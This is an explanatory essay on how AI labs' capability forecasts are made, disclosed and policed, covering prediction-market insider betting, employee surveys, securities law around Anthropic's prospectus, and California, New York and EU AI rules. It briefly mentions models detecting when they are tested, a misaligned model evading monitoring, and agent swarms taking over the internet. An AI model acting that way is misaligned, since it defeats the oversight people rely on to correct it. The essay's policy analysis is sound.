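Polymarket records its trades on a public ledger under pseudonyms, so outsiders can look for suspicious patterns. The data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 bets that 60 accounts had made on OpenAI-related events since March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. Two days after OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive in 2023, another new account bet that he would return and won over $16,000.

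Unusual Whales judged the bets by the account's age, trading history and stake size, which don't prove who placed them. A fair test would also count the new accounts that bet just as heavily and lost. Thirteen new accounts are unlikely to have all been right by luck, but a rumour about the launch might have attracted them. Even if insiders placed the bets, they revealed only when a product would launch, less than two days ahead, and nothing about what it could do.

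In May 2026 US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, over bets on what people search for. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that Spagnuolo used confidential data to bet about $2.75 million on Polymarket in late 2025 and made a profit of about $1.2 million. One winning bet was that the singer D4vd would be Google's most-searched person of the year, which most traders had thought almost impossible, according to OPB's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026). Google put Spagnuolo on leave. The case does not involve AI models, but a court's ruling on it could apply equally to someone who bets on a benchmark score.

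### What the rules forbid

OpenAI's policy bars staff from using confidential information for personal gain, and the company says this includes prediction markets. In *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026), the law firm Debevoise urges other companies to check that their own policies cover these markets.

Kalshi also polices its users. In February it suspended an editor for the YouTube star MrBeast, and reported the editor to federal regulators, over about $4,000 of suspiciously successful bets related to the star (GBH, 2026). It has since begun asking people in some sensitive markets to disclose where they work and set up a channel for tips, according to 蕃新聞's *Google工程師靠內部數據狂賺120萬美元 預測市場爆發內線交易危機* (2026).

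US authorities treat betting on an employer's secrets as a possible crime. Akin Gump's *DOJ and CFTC Bring New Insider Trading Cases in Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that misusing corporate or government information this way may count as commodities fraud and wire fraud. The courts haven't settled whether it does. The commodities charge depends on prediction-market contracts being swaps, a type of financial contract that federal law regulates. Lawyers for Spagnuolo, the accused Google engineer, deny that they are, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). They also argue that a foreigner betting on a foreign platform is outside US jurisdiction, and that the information had no commercial value to Google.

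In October a Manhattan judge was considering similar questions in the case of a former special forces soldier who had bet on the removal of Venezuela's president (Fisher, 2026, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*). Even if the defendants win, employers can still dismiss staff who trade on secrets.

An employee's bet adds the most information to a market's price when the employee knows something the public doesn't, but the employer usually has a right to keep that knowledge confidential. If labs and exchanges enforced their rules perfectly, prices would reflect only what outsiders could work out for themselves.

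Allowing the bets would cause other problems. In the benchmark example, the employee's profit comes from people who sold too cheaply. If they expected to face insiders often, they would offer fewer contracts or stop trading, and the market would become less useful. Staff could also profit by delaying a launch or spoiling a test, and a lab that feared this would tell its employees less. The chance of profit also doesn't encourage early warnings, since a bet is safest just before the news comes out.

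### Forecasts that staff are allowed to make

A lab could avoid most of this by letting staff forecast without trading. Each quarter, an outside organisation could ask a random sample of employees for probabilities on a fixed list of dated questions. It would publish a hash of the results immediately, then the average and spread of the answers on a date set in advance. It could wait about six months to publish forecasts about the next model, but publish forecasts about 2030 straight away.

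Random selection and a fixed publication date would stop a lab from choosing whom to ask or dropping results it disliked. They would also prevent the selective follow-up in Anthropic's February survey, in which the company went back only to employees who had given worrying answers. Anthropic's larger August survey came closer to this design, although the company ran it itself.

Small payments based on each person's Brier score would reward careful answers. The organisation shouldn't give one big prize to the best forecaster, because extreme guesses would give someone with average knowledge the best chance of winning.

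Questions about secret projects would be the hardest to include. If only eight people know about a model, their average forecast could reveal that the model exists and what individuals think of it. Asking a wider group would protect the secret, but most of that group would be guessing. Anyone who saw the results before publication could also profit by betting on them. Google displayed its market's prices on its internal home page, and a lab that did the same would be giving every employee a summary of its secrets. Showing early results only to officials or evaluators already bound to confidentiality would be safer.

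### Jacob Coxon's warning

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a pre-training researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reproduces the first, in which he wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Coxon wrote that both companies were racing towards AI that improves itself, and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

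Coxon had worked at the two companies for three years, but only the last four months were at Anthropic. He told Mills (2026), in an interview for *Scoop*, that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still owned OpenAI shares. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he meant what he said, because someone trying to talk up the company's value would have little reason to give them up.

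His evidence was weaker. He told Mills that models detect when people are testing them, and pointed to recent cyber incidents at the labs, but outsiders already knew about both. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would make the company cut corners. This prediction is much milder than the accusation in his first post.

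Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately comment, but some of Coxon's former colleagues did. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the risk of AI killing everyone at more than 10%, but sources differ on the period. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*, gives it as the next decade, while paddo gives it as this decade, which ends about six years earlier.

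Amodei wrote, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." On September 12 he called on the industry to slow down and warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet. The next day, Coxon told NBC that he expected AI's capabilities to be "quite scary" in six months to a year. The forecasts are not independent, since Coxon referred to Amodei's essay in the interview. They would also be hard to grade, because Amodei wrote "could" and Coxon set no test for "scary".

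These replies did confirm one of Coxon's claims, that senior people at Anthropic take the possibility of extinction seriously. They don't show how many colleagues agree, or whether those senior people are right.

A single warning is weak evidence of what a large staff believes, because people who speak out are self-selected. In a hypothetical lab with 1,000 employees, suppose each has a 0.1% chance of resigning in public alarm if the danger is small and a 0.3% chance if it is great. Each employee is three times as likely to resign in alarm if the danger is great. But the chance that at least one of the 1,000 does so is 63% if the danger is small and 95% if it is great, so hearing at least one warning favours great danger by only 1.5 to one.

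A random sample doesn't have this problem. If 20% of staff would be seriously worried in one case and 60% in the other, a survey of 100 would almost certainly show which case was true. The survey would still reflect the staff's shared biases, and it would miss anything its questions didn't cover.

A single employee with evidence can be more useful than a survey, because others can check a dated test result or an internal forecast that contradicts what a lab has told the public. The employee might not have to publish the evidence. At Anthropic, for example, the METR team already working inside the company could compare it with the original records.

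## What must labs disclose by law, and who answers for a misleading forecast?

A lab that forecasts one thing internally and tells the public another may not be breaking the law. In the United States, the main rules on misleading forecasts protect people who buy shares. Newer AI laws are meant to prevent disasters, and mostly leave enforcement to officials. Neither set of rules requires labs to publish dated forecasts of what their models will be able to do.

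### Forecasts in US securities law

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects companies that publish forward-looking statements, such as revenue projections and plans for future products. Investors who sue over such a statement lose if the company labelled it as forward-looking and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. They also lose if they can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. Most courts accept either defense on its own, so a specific enough warning can protect even a forecast that the speaker did not believe.

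The protection covers only companies that already report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and it excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering. Alphabet and Meta therefore have it for their AI forecasts, but private labs don't, and Anthropic didn't have it when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. The protection also doesn't stop the SEC from suing.

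Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes a company liable for a material misstatement in the registration statement it files with the SEC for a public offering, even if nobody meant to deceive. The main part of that statement is the prospectus given to investors. Directors and the banks selling the shares are liable too, unless they can show they investigated with reasonable care. Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion. If revealing a misstatement cut that value by 10%, claims could reach about $8 billion.

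Investors bringing such a claim have to show that the statement was false or misleading when the registration took effect, so a failed forecast is not enough. The Supreme Court explained how this applies to opinions in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had written that it believed its contracts were legal, and the government later sued over some of them. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead if the company omits facts about what it knew or how it formed the opinion that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful but has never consulted a lawyer.

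A lab that writes "we believe our next model will automate most of our research" likewise implies that someone has looked at the evidence. If the lab omitted contrary evidence from its own small-scale training runs, investors might have a case even if its executives sincerely believed the forecast.

Warnings can also protect a forecast in a public offering. Under an older doctrine, courts may find that specific cautions next to a forecast stop it from being misleading. Boilerplate doesn't qualify, and a company may not describe something as a mere possibility when it has already happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook on this ground. Facebook had presented the misuse of its users' data as a risk, although it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused such data.

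Vague optimism is much harder to sue over, because courts call it puffery and assume no reasonable investor relies on it. "Transformative AI is close" would probably qualify. Companies can also often avoid liability by saying nothing. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure omissions do not violate the main anti-fraud rule, although half-truths can. The closest thing to a duty to forecast is an SEC requirement that companies discuss known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to materially affect their results.

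### Anthropic's share prospectus

Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement on June 1, three days before it published *When AI builds itself*. It filed the public version on October 26 and amended it three times before the sale. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared the first three versions' statements about Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration with the company's other publications.

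| Date in 2026 | Document | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report | Leading indicators point to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" |
| October 26 | Original prospectus | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| November 2 | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in the past had not identified such an acceleration until afterwards |
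| November 9 | System card for Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Second amendment | It has "made a determination that we have met this threshold" |

The "may imminently meet" passage, which has attracted the most comment, was therefore out of date eight days later. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic based the passage on internal estimates and expectations for future models. Anthropic based the November 10 determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Between the two, METR reported that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by July, although Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

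The system card and the second amendment are compatible, because the card covers one model and the amendment covers the expected pace of research. But someone who read only the card would have learned that Mythos 5.2 fell short, while a shareholder who read the filing a day later learned that the company had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, though Anthropic said in the card that it would soon publish more about acceleration.

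The determination depends on a forecast, which Anthropic's policy allows. Waiting for proof would be risky, since benchmark scores measure past research. But Zinner points out that the filing doesn't specify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. Investors received the forecast's conclusion without a number or date that anyone could check. METR had seen forecasts for future models that Anthropic would not let it publish.

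Fear of lawsuits may have made Anthropic more candid in the filing. Under the reasoning in the Facebook case, a company that has already missed an acceleration should not warn only that it might miss one, and Anthropic corrected such a warning on November 2. Leaving "may imminently meet" in place would have been risky for the same reason if Anthropic had privately concluded that it had already met the threshold. New data or METR's report could also explain the changes. Anthropic filed the third amendment on November 17, the day before the registration took effect, and Section 11 applies to the wording on the effective date, not to earlier drafts.

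Anthropic's statements outside the filing were looser. The timeline in its June article, *When AI builds itself*, dated the stage at which AI could build and train its own successors "20XX?". Jack Clark had been more specific in an Axios interview a month earlier, saying that AI would more likely than not reach that stage by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that reaching it is the core of the business plan in the prospectus, and that Anthropic claims it will otherwise lose to its rivals.

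In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) counts 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) puts the length at 90 pages. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the risks include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Yet Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger "quite a lot" by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating the problem of controlling AI mostly as an ordinary business matter. A company gets legal protection by listing a risk clearly, but little extra by stating how likely it is, so investors can read a very long list and still not know how likely the risks are.

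No comparable passage is available from OpenAI, which had also filed a confidential draft by the summer, according to PitchBook (2026). A company can keep its draft private until 15 days before it starts presenting to investors, and until then outsiders can't compare OpenAI's draft with its public goal of an automated researcher by 2028. Alphabet and Meta file reports every quarter, but their advertising income is so large that a change in the pace of AI research that is clearly material to Anthropic's investors might not be material to theirs.

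### Does liability make forecasts honest?

In *Credibility of Management Forecasts* (2005), Rogers and Stocken studied whether managers with a reason to mislead, such as financial trouble or plans to trade shares, gave more biased forecasts of their own companies' earnings. They found that these incentives had more effect on the bias when earnings were harder to predict, which made it harder for investors to tell a slanted forecast from an honest mistake.

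Earnings forecasts are easier to check than AI forecasts. The company announces the actual figure within months, under accounting rules, and analysts make rival forecasts throughout. A forecast about AI research in 2028 has no agreed measure and takes years to resolve, and much of the evidence is secret. If Rogers and Stocken's result also holds for AI, long-range capability forecasts should be among the most biased that a company makes.

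Liability also affects which forecasts companies publish. Skinner (1994), in *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News*, found that companies gave advance warning of about 25% of large negative earnings surprises, but of less than 10% of other results. Investors sue after sudden price falls, so managers have a reason to release bad news early. A lab would be doing the equivalent if it admitted that a big training run had gone worse than expected before customers found out for themselves. Labs seldom volunteer such news, though a publicly listed lab will now have more reason to.

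Too much liability can leave investors with fewer forecasts. *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) compares technology and drug companies before and after the 1995 Act. More of them published earnings and sales forecasts once the Act gave the companies legal protection for them. These companies were also booming in the late 1990s, so the law may not explain all of the increase.

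A precedent closer to frontier AI involves Tesla, whose chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted for years that its cars would soon drive themselves. Shareholders sued, and in 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed their complaint, partly because statements about future abilities counted as protected forecasts. That protection does not cover claims about what a product can already do. In 2025 prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a private shopping start-up, with misleading investors by saying that AI completed its purchases. They alleged that the true automation rate was effectively zero.

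A lab weighs the damages for a misleading forecast by the chance of having to pay them. Suppose an exaggerated forecast raises an extra $5 billion, and investors would recover all of it if they won. If they can prove their case one time in ten, the expected cost is $500 million, so the lab still expects to profit from exaggerating. Making forecasts easier to check would therefore deter a lab more than raising the damages, which the law already sets high.

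### What the AI laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of its risk assessment.

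These developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their unreleased models. The summaries are confidential and due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation.

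A lab could therefore greatly exaggerate how soon AI will replace programmers without violating SB 53's ban. The ban would cover a false claim that the lab's next model will be harmless if the lab had no reasonable basis for it. SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers, mainly staff who work on the most serious risks. An employee who believes that a lab misled shareholders would do better to go to the SEC, which in large cases can pay informants 10% to 30% of what it collects.

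New York's RAISE Act, which as amended resembles California's law, applies from January 1, 2027. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and violations include false statements. Charnock and colleagues list the act among the laws that require non-public reports on internal AI use. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

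Companies can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter requires something close to a capability forecast. Each signatory must define risk tiers in its safety framework and estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

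| | California and New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Confidential reports on risk from internal use | Evaluations during development; the full report is due by release |
| Expected capabilities | No forecast | Estimated time of exceeding the highest risk tier reached so far |
| False statements | Civil penalties of up to $1 million in California and $3 million in New York | Under the AI Act, fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher, for misleading answers to the Commission |
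| Who receives the private material | A state office | The European Commission's AI Office |
| In force | January 2026 and January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

The AI Office gets the full framework, but companies have to publish only a summary, and only when this is needed to assess or reduce the risks, so outsiders may never see the estimated dates. The company also defines its own tiers and decides when a model has reached one, the same weakness that made the labs' danger warnings look accurate. Still, the AI Office could keep every estimate and compare it with what the company later declares. After a few years, it would have the first forecasting record that covers several labs and that none of them had selected.

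Most other duties apply to risks that already exist or to models that are about to go on sale. Compute thresholds narrow them further. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so they appear to fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic has published system cards anyway. A company comes under the California law if it trains even one model above the threshold. The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross it, which gives officials advance notice of large training runs but not of what the resulting models will do.

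### Disclosing internal deployments

California and the EU both ask about internal use but specify little of what a lab must report. Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions in four areas.

| Area | Examples of what a lab would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on benchmarks of AI research; how far internal models differ from public ones; the share of computing power for running models that goes to internal ones |
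| Usage | Which tasks the models do; whether they run unsteered for minutes, hours or days; how much of their work on training systems an expert reviews |
| Safety measures | Monitoring, and how hard the lab has tried to defeat it |
| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, and how the lab responds to worrying behaviour |

The answers would help outsiders make their own forecasts. For example, a shift of computing power towards internal use may be a sign that a lab is automating its research faster. But the list has no question about what the lab expects to happen next.

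The main objection is that answers could reveal trade secrets. Rivals who hear of a training run long before release learn about the lab's strategy, and news of a large shift of chips to internal research could push them to race harder. Charnock and colleagues would publish only broad summaries or normalised figures, and give the details to regulators or to auditors bound by confidentiality. Some facts could become public after a short delay. SB 53 already takes a similar approach by letting a developer redact trade secrets from published documents, provided it describes what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keeps the original for five years.

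Disclosing safety measures poses a more serious security risk than disclosing capabilities. An attacker or a misaligned model could use a detailed account of a lab's monitoring to avoid it. Confidential reporting reduces this risk but creates another copy of the information for someone to steal.

Testing also takes staff time and chips, and complicated tests of AI agents are hard to run reliably. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They think this is manageable because labs already run such tests for public releases. They admit they can't remove the risk that a regulator will dislike what it learns, but that possibility is much of the reason for the public to want these reports.

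### Why a release date is a poor deadline

Laws often require disclosure when a model is released because labs already test the model and publish a system card then. But staff are usually rushing to launch, and a report that could delay the launch is likely to be done quickly and badly. The information also comes late, because a lab may have already been using the model on its own research for two or three months. During that time, someone could have stolen the model, or it could have introduced errors into its successor.

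A reporting deadline tied to a model's release doesn't apply if the lab never releases the model. It could even encourage secrecy, since a lab that found the report burdensome could avoid it by keeping its best model in-house. This matters most if AI greatly speeds up research, because a lab might then gain more from using a model than from selling it.

A fixed schedule avoids much of this. If labs reported quarterly, a model completed at a random time would appear in a report after about six weeks on average and three months at most. A second rule could require labs to report any internal model that is much more capable than the public ones and has been in use for longer than a set period. A short delay before publication would protect launch plans. Requiring a report before any internal use would be safer in principle, but it would recreate the rush earlier, and companies would resist it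 more.

Quarterly reporting relies on the last model as a guide to the next, which works only while progress between reports is modest. Anthropic's released models have recently gained about 7.5 points a quarter on the company's capabilities index. If that pace doubled, they would gain about 15 points between quarterly reports, and regulators would need reports every six weeks to keep the gain between reports at 7.5 points.

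The law could also require each report to include a forecast for the next one. A lab that reports its scores on four benchmarks every quarter could add the probability that its best internal model will pass a stated score on each benchmark by the next report. Regulators would then have 16 forecasts a year to grade, with little extra work for the lab.
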